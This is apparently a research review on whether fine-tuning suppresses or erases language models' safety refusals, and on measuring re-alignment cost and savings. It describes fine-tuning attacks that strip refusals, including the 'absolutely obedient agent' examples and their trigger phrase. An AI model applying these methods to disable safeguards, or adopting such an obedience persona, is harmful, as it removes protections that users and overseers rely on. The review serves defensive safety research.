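# Re-alignment cost as a measure of how deeply fine-tuning erased safety training

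## How fine-tuning weakens refusals, and what may be left

Safety training teaches a large language model to refuse harmful requests. Further training on other material can weaken those refusals, sometimes after as few as a hundred examples. We can't tell from the model's answers whether the later training destroyed what safety training had built or only stopped it from controlling the output. One proposed way to find out is to measure re-alignment cost, the amount of retraining needed to restore the refusals.

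### Safety training and fine-tuning

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting base model as having broad knowledge of language and the world, but no safeguards and no ability yet to follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and human judgements about which answers are better. Safety training is usually part of post-training, although *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) notes that some recent methods start it during pretraining. Safety training aims to produce refusals, which are replies that decline harmful requests.

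Fine-tuning trains the finished model further, usually on a much smaller data set that suits it to a particular job. Each update changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the answers in the data set become more probable. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The model then uses W₀ + (α/r)BA in place of a weight matrix W₀, where only the thin matrices A and B change, r is their shared inner dimension and α is a scaling constant. With r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million.

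Benign fine-tuning uses ordinary data, while harmful fine-tuning uses data that has harmful content or was chosen to weaken safety. Benign fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, which is more surprising. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, refuses to explain how to rob a bank. After brief LoRA training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, it starts to lay out a plan. When it is instead given the same amount of training on school mathematics problems, it still refuses.

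### How researchers count refusals

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. A second language model, the judge, reads each request with its answer and labels the answer safe or unsafe, and the unsafe answers count toward the ASR. One common test set, HEx-PHI, has 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories of prohibited use, so an ASR of 80% means 264 unsafe answers.

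Small differences in ASR between papers mean little, because teams count different answers as successful attacks and judges sometimes disagree. Some teams have the judge score harmfulness from 1 to 5 and count only the fives. Cao and colleagues have it sort the answers into four kinds and count only those that comply. The other three kinds are refusals, incoherent replies, and deflections, which lecture the user or offer something safe in place of what was asked for. Their two judges agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases after LoRA and 93.3% after full fine-tuning, but there were no human labels to check either judge against.

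Much of the later work builds on *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, both of which had refused nearly everything in the test set. After training on a handful of harmful examples, each model answered at least half of the harmful requests. Ordinary instruction data did less damage, but one pass through Alpaca still raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Because harmful data weakened refusals so quickly, Qi and colleagues suggested that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes". They named two possible causes for the effect of ordinary data, forgetting and a tension between being helpful and being harmless, but tested neither.

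Newer models have the same weakness, and the method of fine-tuning makes a large difference. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4%. After LoRA, the ASR was 2.4% with 100 examples and 44.8% with 5,000. The two methods used different learning rates and batch sizes, so the gap can't be attributed to LoRA alone. But Cao and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning weakened refusals more. On three instruction data sets, the same model complied with 34–59% of harmful requests after LoRA and 54–84% after full fine-tuning. The data also matter. When Cao and colleagues used LoRA on seven chat models, Alpaca weakened refusals every time, while mathematics and medical-exam questions mostly had little effect. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by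 23 to 35 points after training on mathematics problems.

### Suppression and removal

Two chat models can each answer 80% of the requests in a harmful test set for different reasons. One may have undergone suppression, in which the structure that safety training built is still in the weights but later training overrides it. The other may have undergone removal, in which the structure is gone and developers would have to teach refusals again. ASR is 80% for both, because the judge evaluates only the text of the answers, which doesn't show why the model complied. Intermediate cases are also possible, since fine-tuning could wear away part of the structure and override the rest.

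Hsiung and colleagues incidentally produced two models with different training histories and nearly the same harmfulness score. They trained one copy of Llama-2-7B to follow instructions without any safety data, and it scored 63.33%. Another copy, whose training included about 7,700 safety examples, scored 3.33% at first and 64.00% after harmful fine-tuning on 100 examples. We can't tell from that last score whether the second copy kept much of its safety training or none.

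The amount of repair needed depends on whether fine-tuning suppressed the structure behind refusals or erased it. A suppressed structure needs only enough training to become dominant again, and the restored refusals should cover the same range of requests as the original safety training. If the structure is gone, a small repair set may teach the model to refuse little beyond requests that resemble the repair examples. A test set close to those examples would give the same low attack success rate (ASR) in both cases.

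The difference therefore also affects how far a repaired model can be trusted. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared models whose ASR was equally close to zero but whose histories differed. For each of three sizes of Qwen1.5, an open model family from Alibaba, the researchers gave one copy safety training directly and trained another on 1,000 harmful examples before giving it the same safety training. When both copies then went through identical harmful fine-tuning, the exposed copy lost its refusals faster in the early stages at all three sizes. The copies differed only slightly internally, with the exposed copy having on average at most about 0.1 more harmful concepts among the top 20 that the researchers read out at each point. The experiment shows that models can pass the same test and still differ in how long their refusals last under further fine-tuning, but it does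 not reproduce the repair of a weakened model, because the harmful examples came before the safety training.

### Recognition, link and wording

"Safety structure" is a loose phrase because refusal has several parts. The model has to detect that a request is harmful, that detection has to lead it to decline, and it has to produce a refusal and keep to it. Fine-tuning could leave any one of these intact while damaging the others.

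Researchers test whether a model recognizes harmful requests with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). Cao and colleagues fitted probes to eight safety-trained models and applied them unchanged to 138 versions that had gone through benign fine-tuning. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before. In every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, a randomly chosen harmful request outscored a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.8% of the time. This figure is so high partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from new collections, the probes separated the two kinds less well even before fine-tuning, and in versions whose refusals had weakened, they kept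 a median of 84% of their original separation.

Recognition of harm seems to survive harmful fine-tuning as well. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) used 300 harmful examples to bring three models to an attack success rate of 97–98%, and probes on the later layers still scored above 0.97 out of 1. Because they fitted a new probe to each model, this shows that the information is still present, but not that the model represents it in the same way as before. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that harmfulness and refusal correspond to different directions in a model's activations, and that harmful fine-tuning barely affects the model's internal judgement of harm.

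The ability to recognise harmful requests may never have come from safety training, so its survival after fine-tuning does not prove that the training was only suppressed. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models with their post-trained versions. Probes could already separate harmful from harmless requests in the base models, and post-training did not systematically improve that separation. But in all 18 pairs, post-training increased how much more the model's MLP blocks (one of the two kinds of component in each layer) push the output towards refusal words on harmful requests than on harmless ones. A fine-tuned model that still recognises harm may therefore have kept only what it learned in pretraining, so the link from recognition to refusal is the better place to look for what safety training added.

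The link does change under benign fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues also read their frozen probes at the last token before the answer begins, where the model selects its first word. In the versions whose harmful compliance had risen by ten points or more, the probes kept a median of only 38% of their original separation there, against 87% in the others. Across all 138 versions, those with larger rises in compliance tended to keep less separation (a rank correlation of −0.87). New probes fitted to each weakened version reached 67%, so part of the loss occurs because the information is rearranged, and refitting does not recover the rest. These are correlations, and the team makes no claim about cause.

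Guo and colleagues argue for suppression more directly. They decoded each layer's state as though it were the model's final output and tracked the scores of refusal words and compliant words across layers. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal score still climbed through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. Suppression should produce this pattern, in which the refusal signal remains but the compliance signal is stronger. Their other main experiment provides little evidence about what the fine-tuned model had kept. Copying the last layer's state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing, but almost no computation follows the last layer, so the copied state already contains the safety-trained model's decision.

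The wording of a refusal is the least informative of the three. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests. They then forced base models, which had no safety training, to begin their answers with such phrases. The Llama-2-7B base model's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The model had evidently learned in pretraining how text that opens with a refusal tends to continue. So a model can produce convincing refusals with no safety structure behind them if the first few words are supplied.

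After harmful fine-tuning, even a refusal opening does not reliably lead to a refusal. In one of the models that Tian and colleagues fine-tuned, a refusal opening had a probability above 0.9 for 32 test requests, but in 22 of those cases the reply went on to harmful content. The training method also affects how far into an answer the effect of safety training extends. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of training that lowers the probability of unsafe words about three times as strongly as a standard method, and the gain extends well past the opening.

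### Re-alignment cost as a test

Re-alignment means training a model again on safety examples after its refusals have weakened, and re-alignment cost is, roughly, the least such training that brings ASR down to a chosen level. Of the two models that answer 80% of harmful requests, the one with its safety structure intact should need only a few examples before that structure controls its behavior again, while the other has to learn refusing from the start. Researchers therefore tend to read a low cost as a sign of suppression and a high cost as a sign of removal. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with few examples after benign fine-tuning and took this as a sign of suppression. Unlike a probe, the test measures the model's behavior, so it gives evidence about whether recognizing a harmful request still leads to refusal, as well as about recognition itself. But base models already separate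 harmful from harmless requests and can continue a refusal once it has begun, so learning to refuse for the first time may also take only a few examples. A low cost is therefore hard to interpret until someone has measured the cost for a comparable model that never had safety training.

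## How to measure the cost of restoring refusals

Re-alignment cost depends on how a team retrains the weakened model, which safety examples it uses and how many harmful answers it still accepts at the end. A definition of the cost has to specify all three before anyone measures it, because otherwise two teams can get different results for the same model.

### A definition of the cost

A safety example is a harmful request paired with a refusal, and a recipe is every setting of the training apart from the examples. If a researcher trains a weakened model on n safety examples under a fixed recipe, the resulting ASR depends partly on luck. Some examples work better than others, and training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, which a number called the seed controls. Let A(model, n) be the average ASR over many draws of examples and many seeds. The re-alignment cost at a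 threshold t is then

N(model, t) = the smallest n for which A(model, n) ≤ t.

Suppose the average ASR is 60% after 4 examples, 12% after 8 and 3% after 16. With a threshold of 5%, the re-alignment cost is between 9 and 16 examples. More runs at sizes within that range would narrow it.

A single successful repair gives only an upper limit on N, the smallest number of safety examples that restores refusals. Guo and colleagues found that 10 examples were enough after brief benign fine-tuning, so N is at most 10 for their recipe. To find N itself, they would also need a smaller set that fails. If even the largest set tested fails, we know only that N is higher than that.

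The definition averages over draws of examples, but one could also measure the smallest set that works at all. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, measured something close to this best case by repairing models with a single example selected from 256 candidates. They favored examples that brought the repaired model's output on harmful requests close to that of the original safety-trained model. The count of one therefore leaves out the information from the original model that was used in selection. The best case shows how little new data can be enough, but a developer deciding how much safety data to collect needs the average.

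### Running the measurement

The researcher first saves the weakened model's weights as a checkpoint. Every run starts from that checkpoint, so one copy trains on 1 safety example, another on 2, another on 4, and so on. Separate runs take more compute than adding examples to a single run, but in a single run the model would already have trained for a long time on the first 8 examples by the time it reached 16.

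Each copy then responds to harmful requests that are not in its repair set. Zhang and colleagues checked that none of their 256 candidates overlapped with the two collections they used for testing. The copies should also respond to harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of 0%. When Zhang and colleagues repaired a model by adding a correction directly to its weights, the model began to refuse ordinary requests if the correction was too strong.

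*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) includes a test of weakened refusals that would also suit re-alignment. It uses 420 harmful prompts, plus 350 benign ones to catch needless refusals. A language model from a different family than the model under test judges the answers. Searching the answers for stock refusal phrases misses refusals in fine-tuned models, and how many it misses depends on the model's style. In a measurement of re-alignment cost, that error would make a repaired model look unrepaired and so inflate N.

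The same experiment uses five seeds. Each seed draws a new sample of training data, which all the compared methods share. Someone comparing two weakened models could likewise train both on the same repair sets, so that neither benefits from a luckier draw.

Repetition matters because the test is noisy near a low threshold. On a test set of 330 requests, a model with a true ASR of 5% usually scores between 3% and 7%. Even a score of 0% is compatible with a true rate of almost 1%.

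### Settings that change the result

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. If a researcher lowers it, the same examples may no longer be enough, and N rises even though the weakened model is the same. The number of epochs (passes through the data) and the batch size (examples processed before each update) also affect N, because they determine how many updates the same examples produce. N also depends on whether the repair changes all the weights or uses LoRA.

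The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the model's weights, can carry over information from earlier training. AdamW, a common optimizer, computes each update from running averages of past gradients. If those averages are left over from the fine-tuning that weakened the refusals, they will influence the first repair updates. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, avoided this in a study of how fast a language model relearns facts. Each run loaded only the checkpoint's weights and started a new optimizer, with a constant learning rate.

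When the sets are small, the choice of examples can determine the result. Zhang and colleagues tried 14 single examples separately on a harmfully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the ASR afterwards ranged from 0% to 16.4%. Eight of the examples brought it below 5%, but the average was 5.9%. With a 5% threshold, the best-case re-alignment cost is therefore one example, although a single example does not meet the threshold on average.

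A fixed threshold such as 5% suits a model that originally refused almost every harmful request. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 answered 23.6% of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning. Bringing it down to 5% would mean teaching it to refuse requests it originally answered. For such models it makes more sense to set t at the original ASR and to report that choice, since a looser threshold can only lower the re-alignment cost.

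The training service can also limit the measurement by requiring a minimum number of examples. Zhang and colleagues had to use 10 examples to repair GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts no fewer. This minimum would hide any difference between a model that needs one example and a model that needs nine.

### Examples and updates

Researchers can count the cost in safety examples or in training updates, and the two counts can rank the same repairs differently. With n examples, E epochs and batches of B examples, the number of updates is

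U = E × ⌈n / B⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up, because an incomplete last batch still produces an update.

Guo and colleagues' repair used ten times as many examples as Zhang and colleagues' but the same number of updates. Zhang and colleagues trained on one example for 10 epochs, which makes 10 updates. Guo and colleagues used ten examples, and the only recovery recipe they report has 5 epochs and batches of 8. Ten examples need two batches, so each epoch has 2 updates and the whole repair has 10.

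Guo and colleagues used batches of 20 when they first gave their models extra safety training. If they had kept that batch size for the repair, all ten examples would have fitted into one batch, and the repair would have taken only 5 updates. It would then have used ten times as much data as the one-example repair but half as many updates.

| Repair | Examples | Epochs | Batch size | Updates | Learning rate |
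|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Guo and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hypothetical, with batches of 20 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Equal numbers of updates don't mean equal amounts of change either, since Zhang and colleagues used twice the learning rate. The models had also been trained differently beforehand. We can't tell from the table which team's models had lost more of their safety training.

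When the number of epochs stays fixed, enlarging the repair set also increases the number of updates. Under Guo and colleagues' recipe, going from 10 to 50 examples raises the number of updates from 10 to 35. If 50 examples succeed where 10 fail, the cause could be the additional data or the additional training. A researcher can separate the two by giving every set the same number of updates, or by holding the set fixed and testing the model after each update. To help judge whether fine-tuning suppressed the safety training or removed it, it would be best to report both counts. The number of examples shows how much information the model needs about when to refuse, and the number of updates roughly indicates how far its weights have to move.

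### Savings

To interpret the cost of restoring refusals, we need to compare it with the cost of teaching them for the first time. Ebbinghaus made the same kind of comparison in his study of memory, *Memory* (1885). He studied series of syllables until he could first recite them from memory, and counted the time or repetitions this took. After an interval, he learned them again. He measured what he had retained by how much less work this took than memorizing "a similar but entirely new series" (quoted in Matuschak's notes on the book). According to SuperMemo, a company that sells language courses, he saved 58% of the work after 20 minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after 31 days.

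Applied to refusals, the formula for savings is

savings = 1 − N(weakened model, t) / N(never-aligned reference, t).

The never-aligned reference is a comparable model that never had safety training. Suppose the weakened model needs 10 safety examples to start refusing again. If the reference needs 40, the savings are 75%, and the earlier safety training still makes a large difference. If the reference also needs 10, the savings are zero, and the small number shows only that refusing is easy to learn. Savings can be negative if the intervening fine-tuning made refusals harder to learn than they were at first. If both models need only one example, the count is too coarse to show any difference, so the researcher would have to compare updates or the probability of a refusal instead.

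Ebbinghaus assumed that a relearned series and a newly learned one were in a similar inner state once he could recite them. That assumption is less safe for language models. The *DANGERLENS* experiment showed that two models with an ASR near zero can differ in how long their refusals survive further fine-tuning. Savings therefore compare how much training models need to reach the same test score, not necessarily the same state.

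### Savings in neural networks

Early neural networks seemed to forget much more abruptly than people do. French, in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), describes an experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen trained a network until it had thoroughly learned 17 simple sums. When they then trained it on something new, it abruptly forgot the sums. Zhou notes that researchers later qualified such results by measuring savings, which is how much faster a network relearns something than it first learned it, because a network that fails a test may still relearn quickly.

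Hinton and Plaut (1987) give one reason for quick relearning in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*. They trained a small network on 100 random pairs of input and output patterns until it had learned them all. They then trained it on 5 new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones, and retrained it on only some of the original 100. Early in the retraining, the pairs they left out improved nearly as much as the retrained ones, even when they retrained just 10. Because the pairs were random, those 10 contained no information about the other 90, so the improvement must have come from what the network had kept. The network stores each pair across many weights, and correcting a few pairs pushes all the weights back towards their earlier values.

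Hinton and Plaut calculated the size of this effect for a simpler network whose weights have drifted at random. If the patterns consist of random zeros and ones, a small correction to one pair improves another by an expected 25% of what direct retraining would achieve. When k pairs are retrained together, the expected improvement in an untouched pair, as a share of the improvement in a retrained one, is

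0.25k / (1 + 0.25(k − 1)).

This gives 77% for 10 pairs and 94% for 50. The effect weakens as retraining continues. In the geometric version of the argument, the chance that the untouched pairs improve at the very start doesn't depend on how far the weights have drifted. So early improvement on untrained material can show that an old solution exists without showing how badly later training damaged it.

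Harmful requests, unlike random patterns, have much in common, so even a model learning to refuse for the first time could generalize from 10 examples to many others. A repair that spreads from 10 requests to hundreds of others is therefore not enough to conclude that the old safety training has come back. Only a comparison with the reference can show how much of the spread is due to earlier training.

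The reference also needs as much other training as the weakened model had. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, Davidson and Mozer (2019) trained an image-recognition network on ten tasks in turn, while continuing to train it on the earlier ones. They counted the training trials it needed to reach 95% accuracy. Old tasks took less retraining each time, which is a form of savings. But from the third task on, new tasks also became easier to learn. If they had compared the trials needed to relearn a task only with the trials needed to learn it originally, they would have mistaken this general improvement for memory of the task.

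For refusals, the best reference would start from the same base model, receive the same instruction training without the safety examples, and then go through the same fine-tuning as the weakened model. A publicly released chat model can't serve as this reference. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Guo and colleagues used as their baseline, had already received safety training from Meta. The base model isn't ideal either, because it hasn't learned to follow instructions and the measured cost would include teaching it to. The copy of Llama-2-7B that Hsiung and colleagues trained to follow instructions without safety data is closer to the best reference.

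### Relearning invented facts

Zhou built a matched reference of this kind for facts. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, and 576 invented facts, such as "the element of Myrorak is zoridium". Zhou rejected any candidate fact for which the model already ranked the chosen answer first.

Zhou gave the model three histories with each fact. In the "learned" history, it trained on the correct statement, such as that Myrorak's element was zoridium. In the "control" history, it read about Myrorak's registry code and about something else whose element was zoridium, so it saw both names but never the connection between them. In the "wrong" history, it learned that Myrorak's element was queltrium. Zhou rotated the facts through the histories across runs, so each fact could serve as its own comparison.

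Zhou then trained all the versions on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, with no review of the old ones. After 100 steps of this stream, Zhou started the relearning runs. Each run trained on the same two statements of the correct fact. Zhou tested progress with differently worded questions, measuring the log-odds, in nats, of the correct answer among the eight possible answers. For each history, Zhou averaged the gains since the start of relearning, measured after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates.

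Facts that the model had once learned gained 0.177 nats more on average than the control facts, a modest advantage equivalent to multiplying the odds of the correct answer by about 1.19. The advantage was positive for each of the three seeds, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Zhou measured it on 192 facts set aside for the final test, after using the other 384 to tune the procedure.

The "wrong" history gave no advantage over the control (a difference of −0.002 nats), so earlier practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element doesn't seem to explain the result. The comparison isn't conclusive, because learning a competing answer may slow relearning and hide a small benefit from practice.

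Zhou also expressed the advantage in updates. Previously learned facts reached a probability of 0.9 about 0.69 updates sooner than control facts. A separate group of facts that the model had never seen took a median of 3.7–4.0 updates, so the saving was about 18% of the updates needed to learn new facts. This percentage is less certain than the main result, because the new facts were a separate group and one seed's interval included zero. It also differs slightly from the savings formula above. Zhou divided the difference between learned and control facts by the number of updates for new facts, which excludes any benefit from having seen the names before. Comparing learned facts directly with new ones would have included that benefit.

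Forgetting was only partial when relearning began. The learned facts were still 0.38–0.43 nats ahead of the control facts, a larger gap than the advantage in relearning. Zhou measured each history's gain from its own starting point and also adjusted for the remaining gap in two ways. The advantage stayed positive in every seed. An attempt to force deeper forgetting nearly closed the gap, but only by ruining the model's ability to predict text, so the experiment doesn't show whether savings survive complete forgetting. Between steps 50 and 250 of the stream, the advantage stayed at 0.18–0.21 nats while the gap in the model's answers shrank and then widened again, so over that range the answers were a poor guide to how much easier relearning would be.

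### Relearning a lost language

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, studied a case of nearly complete loss. To model international adoptees, who lose their first language after moving abroad as children, they trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another. After 4,000 updates in French, the German-trained models predicted 25.9% of the next units of German text correctly, compared with 25.4% when the audio was scrambled, so they were getting almost no useful information from German speech.

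When retrained on German, these models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French, and in 12.8% fewer steps than models that had learned English and then French. Most of the savings therefore depended on the earlier exposure to German rather than on having learned some other language first.

To find where the advantage came from, Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of layers between the German-first and French-only models. Swapping the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound, reduced the advantage most. According to the abstract, the advantage disappeared, but according to the main text, the swap removed a significant fraction of it. The main text's more cautious wording is the better guide because it compares the swaps by which left the smallest gap.

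The size of the savings is as informative as their existence. The models still needed about 86% of the training that a model new to German needed, so most of what they had learned no longer helped. They seem to have kept a foundation in processing sound rather than a hidden but working command of German. A weakened chat model could show savings for a similar reason if it had kept some features that help with learning refusals but had lost the link that produces refusals.

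### The same controls for refusals

Zhou's histories translate fairly directly into an experiment on safety training. The control model would need separate training on harmful topics and on refusals. For example, it could learn to classify harmful texts by subject and to decline harmless requests it can't fulfill, such as a request for today's weather. This would show whether savings come from the connection between harm and refusal or from earlier training on each of them.

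| History | In Zhou's experiment | For refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | A name with its correct answer | Harmful requests with refusals |
| Control | The name and the answer, never together | Harmful topics and refusals, never together |
| Wrong | The name with an incorrect answer | Harmful requests with another fixed reply, such as a restatement of the request |
| New | Facts the model has never seen | Instruction training with neither harmful topics nor refusals |

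All four models would then go through the same benign or harmful fine-tuning, and the researcher would re-align them with the same examples, the same recipe and new optimizers. Their ASR should be about equal before re-alignment starts. A model at 60% is closer to a threshold of 5% than one at 90%, and might reach it sooner even if its earlier training gave it no other advantage. To decide what counts as equal, the researcher would first have to measure how much ASR varies between models that differ only in their seed. Zhou had planned to require models with different training histories to behave nearly identically, but the margin turned out to be smaller than the usual difference between two models with the same history but different seeds.

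A researcher could also adapt the layer exchange by replacing groups of layers in the weakened model with those of the never-aligned reference and measuring the re-alignment cost again. The MLP blocks would be a natural place to start, since Weng and colleagues found that post-training strengthens the push towards refusal words there. If the savings vanished only when the researcher replaced the MLP blocks, that would connect the low re-alignment cost to the part of the model that safety training is known to change.

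Zhou could invent facts that no model had seen, but it is harder to find a model to which refusals are new, because base models have already learned from ordinary text how refusals tend to continue. An experiment could invent the prohibition as well, for instance by training a model to refuse all questions about a fictional mineral. That would cleanly measure savings for a refusal rule, but the result might not apply to refusals of real harmful requests, which draw on much that the model learned in pretraining.

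## Continual-learning evidence that forgotten tasks often remain stored

Continual learning is the study of how networks learn tasks in sequence and how later tasks damage performance on earlier ones. When a network fails an old task, researchers must determine whether the ability was suppressed or removed, as they must when a model stops refusing. They often use invented facts to study this, because they then know exactly when each fact first appeared in training.

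### Abilities that survive fine-tuning

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small language models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them in six ways to stop writing twists. They then trained these models on twists again, alongside a control model that had seen none in pretraining. Two of the six fine-tuned models started level with the control, writing twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 updates they had reached 56% and 44%, against 31% for the control, which had caught up by 3,000 updates. This early lead, a form of savings, suggests that fine-tuning had hidden the ability rather than deleted it.

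Jain and colleagues describe fine-tuning as adding a "wrapper", a small, local change on top of an older ability. In a counting task, they restored much of the original behavior by deleting 5 to 15 neurons.

The survival of pretrained abilities doesn't tell us whether refusals also survive fine-tuning. In this picture, safety training is itself a wrapper over a pretrained model's ability to answer harmful requests, and Jain and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on an unrelated task could remove that wrapper.

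### Questions about invented people

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, separated stored knowledge from the ability to use it. They pretrained a new language model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They then trained it to answer questions about these people, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" The model already held the facts, so it only had to learn to give them as answers. The researchers call this ability to apply stored knowledge to a given task *task alignment*, a term that isn't specific to safety.

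In the last stage, the model learned to answer the same kinds of questions about 20,000 new people. It had not been trained on their biographies, so it had to learn the facts and the answers together. Within the first 150 updates, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. With other optimizers and learning rates, the drop came 200 to 6,000 updates into training, so instability at the start of training doesn't explain it.

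To find out whether the old facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model saved throughout training, retrained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 updates scored nearly 100%. The copy from the end of training, after 62,500 updates on the new people, still scored 96%.

The retrained half contains no information about the test half, because each person's attributes are random, like Hinton and Plaut's random pairs. (The employer's city is an exception, since it follows from the employer.) The correct answers on the test half must therefore have come from what the weights still held. The scoring also supports this reading, since the recovery test counts an answer only if every token is right, while the curve that fell to 10% tracks only the probability of the correct first token.

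Zheng and colleagues use the term *spurious forgetting* for a drop in performance that occurs because the model has lost task alignment, while the knowledge remains stored. They formally define knowledge as retained if further training on non-overlapping data can bring the model's loss on the old task back to its original level, with no limit on how much training that takes.

### How much returns and how cheaply

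The omission matters because the recovery test involved a large amount of training. According to the paper's appendix, the old questions covered 50,000 people. At six questions per person, half of the set is 150,000 questions. At the batch size Zheng and colleagues used for fine-tuning, one pass through that half takes 3,125 updates, about twenty times as many as the collapse took.

The test therefore measures how much of the old knowledge can return. Re-alignment cost measures how cheaply a behavior returns.

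The large amount of retraining data also leaves open whether task alignment survived. Retraining on 150,000 questions may be enough to teach question answering to a model that has the facts but has never seen a question. In that case, the experiment shows that the facts survived, but the link from facts to answers could have been lost and relearned. That link is the closest counterpart to what safety training adds to a chat model.

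Image classifiers can retain information about old tasks but need a lot of old data to use it. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) trained networks on a sequence of tasks while replaying a stored sample of old images. They measured accuracy on the old tasks using both the network's own output layer and a new linear probe fitted to its internal features. Replaying a small sample kept the probe accurate, so the features still separated the old classes. The output layer needed far more replay, and the gap between its accuracy and the probe's closed only when they replayed nearly all the old data.

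Their explanation is that many boundaries can separate a few stored images perfectly, but most of them misclassify the images that weren't stored. Replay during new training prevents forgetting rather than reversing it, so the experiment doesn't measure how much training relearning would take. But it gives a reason to doubt that a high re-alignment cost proves removal, since a model may need many examples to correctly use something it still has.

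### Ten examples to break refusals and ten to restore them

Zheng and colleagues also ran a small safety experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which initially refused every request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. They fine-tuned it on ten examples, written by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" (AOA). None of the examples is explicitly toxic. In one, the user asks for something funny about cats, and the model declares its obedience before telling a joke. All ten examples fit in one batch, so ten epochs made only ten updates, yet the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0% to 99.8%.

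For the repair, they had the original chat model answer ten harmful requests from a different collection, and it refused all ten. Training on these refusals for ten epochs, again ten updates, lowered the ASR to 0.77%. With a threshold of 1%, the re-alignment cost under this recipe is therefore at most ten examples. The one-example repair by Zhang and colleagues also took ten updates.

After the repair, the model went back to refusing requests that opened with "AOA, execute my instruction", the phrase that the attack had tied to obedience. Every test request opened with this phrase, but the repair requests, as the paper prints them, did not, so the repair generalized in a way that the ASR alone doesn't show.

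Other features of the experiment make the low number harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues didn't try a smaller repair set or compare against a model that had never been aligned, so the savings are unknown. The refusals were in the original model's own words, which probably made them easier to relearn. One of the ten requests asked how to evict a tenant *legally*, and the reply refused as though the request were for an illegal method. A repair set like that may teach a model to refuse too much.

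Zheng and colleagues treat the safety result as another case of spurious forgetting, partly because it seems implausible that ten examples could erase the effect of more than 100,000. The biography experiments give some reason for caution. The model forgot little when each new task covered only 20 or 200 people, and forgetting became pronounced only at 2,000, whereas refusals collapsed after ten examples. The obedience examples directly target the behavior that was lost, while questions about new people do not, so the two collapses may have different causes.

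The strongest sign of spurious forgetting outside the invented biographies comes from Zheng and colleagues' training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight ordinary tasks in sequence. The model's score on classifying the tone of financial statements fell from 37% to exactly 0% after it learned science questions, then rose to 62% after the next task, arithmetic. Its score on detecting the stance of Chinese social media posts went from 44% to 0% and back to 42%. Both scores recovered without the model seeing any old examples again. Since even guessing should score above zero on a classification task, the model had probably stopped giving answers in the expected form.

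### Near-orthogonal updates and frozen layers

To explain the collapse, Zheng and colleagues compared the directions in which different stages of training moved the weights. For each stage, they took the total change in a weight matrix, found the directions that account for almost all of it, and measured the angle between these and the corresponding directions from another stage. An angle near 0° means both stages changed the weights within the same space, and an angle near 90° means the changes hardly overlap.

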